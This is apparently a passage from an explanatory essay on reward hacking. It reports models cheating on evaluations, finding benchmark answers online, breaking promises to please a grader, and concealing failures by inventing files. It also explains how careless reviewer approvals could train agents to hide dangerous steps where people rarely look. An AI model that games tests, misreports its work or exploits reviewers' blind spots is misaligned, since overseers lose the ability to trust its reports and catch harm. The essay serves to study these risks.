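There is plenty of recent evidence for this in models. Rogero reports that in June 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to solve programming problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had found a known solution rather than worked one out. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their own evaluation.

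The evidence is less clear on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero found comparisons pointing in both directions, and exceptions for some model families. It can also be hard to produce reward hacking on purpose. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Training models to exploit the loopholes through RL was harder than the researchers had expected. They suspect this is because the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily carry cheating over from one problem to another. In further tests, GPT-OSS models carried it over much more easily.

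Whatever the reason for the cheating, it makes the measurement unreliable. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that when models use unintended solutions, an evaluation may not measure what its designers think it does. Similarly, a reviewer's score on planted commands may not measure her secure habits if she has learned only to recognise the planted ones.

Models, too, may behave differently when they detect a test. In March 2026, according to Rogero, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and looked for the answers online. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of models that treated a choice between a user's wishes and a grader's as a trap, then sided with the user because that seemed to be what the test rewarded.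 Højmark and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

A reviewer who games a planted test may be bored, short of time or worried about her job, and her employer can ask her why she did it. A model's written reasoning offers some clues about why it behaved as it did, but it can omit what influenced the result.

### Is reward what a trained model is after?

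In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training mostly strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. On his account, a model trained this way need not want rewards at all, whereas a reviewer might want a bonus.

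Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that pursue reward. He points out that evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people don't make that their overriding goal. Training also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as a clean floor. He adds that an agent that already cared about clean floors would have a reason not to seize its own reward button, because doing so might train it to stop cleaning.

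Turner later limited the essay's claim to model-free policy-gradient methods like the one in the worked example. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports a reply from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Turner's case is weaker for a system that plans by searching for the action with the highest predicted reward, because it is designed to pursue predicted reward.

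Language models raise a further difficulty because they have already read about rewards, graders and tests before any RL starts. Turner's robot had no notion of reward when its training began, so there were no thoughts about reward to strengthen. The essay left the case of language models open. Turner has since said that their prior knowledge makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model that reliably prefers reward to the task. He also argues that cheating on tests is not evidence of such a preference, because a model that hard-codes the expected answers may have learned that this is how to finish a task.

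Højmark and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

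| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By late in training, the documents' description of the grader made a large difference. On 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader's stylistic preferences, such as the choice of quotation marks, also rose on average over the run. The trend was flatter for preferences between the other parties, such as users and leadership. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

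These results suggest that a model can come to represent the grader and act on that representation, which counts against the view that RL strengthens only task-related behaviour. One result resembles Turner's test. When the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time, although this meant leaving the task unfinished. But a single task can't show that a model reliably prefers reward, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. They deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The invented documents could also have favoured one side in ways the researchers didn't notice.

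In an earlier attempt in the same project, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that other parties shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a coding style, inferred that the leadership would obey the law, and adopted the style. The researchers had to give the parties conflicting preferences to see which one the model followed. Experiments on reviewers need the same care, because a reviewer who checks more after a bonus may want the money or may have inferred that her employer takes security seriously.

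### When careless approvals train the next model

A person's click can become the reward used to update a model. Mitchell and colleagues call the human rater a potentially "exploitable part of the reward channel". The model in the feedback loop described earlier therefore also learns from tired reviewers' mistakes.

The table shows how much a model could learn from different reviewers if an approval scores 1 and a refusal scores 0. The average score is then the approval rate, and the gap in that rate between safe and dangerous actions pushes the model towards safety. The steady reviewer from the earlier example has a catch rate of 80% and a false-block rate of 10%. For Anthropic's testers, we again assume a false-block rate of 3%.

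| Who approves | Average score for a safe action | Average score for a dangerous action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady reviewer | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Steady reviewer who approves half the prompts unread, at random | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Anthropic's testers | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.11 |

Random inattention by reviewers weakens what the model learns but doesn't reverse it. If inattention halves the gap between the scores of safe and unsafe actions, developers need roughly four times as many decisions to detect the gap equally well, and they may be able to collect that many. With the testers' decisions, the gap is less than a sixth of the steady reviewer's, but safe actions still score higher.

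However, inattention is rarely random. Suppose a confident, easily skimmed summary reduces the testers' catch rate from 13.6% to 2%. A dangerous action with such a summary would then score 0.98 on average, while a safe action with a plain summary would score 0.97. Training would favour the dangerous action, and more data would make that outcome more reliable. This doesn't require the model to desire approval, because the update strengthens whatever came before a high score.

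Mitchell and colleagues add that models might learn which failures people tend to miss. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by inventing files or reporting unsupported results. If reviewers always check the first line of a command and rarely the last, their approvals could gradually reward models for putting dangerous steps near the end. This would also undermine trained habits, since a fixed routine has predictable gaps.

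The complete loop is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that any company has made an agent more dangerous by training it on careless approvals. Developers can also use other signals, such as tests, expert review or AI graders, though each has errors that a model could learn to exploit.

To reduce the risk, Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users tire. A company could go further and keep approvals out of the training data by default, and admit only decisions by reviewers who have recently caught a good share of planted dangerous commands. An expert would still need to recheck a random sample of those decisions, because a reviewer who catches planted commands may miss the actions that the model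 has learned to make look safe.
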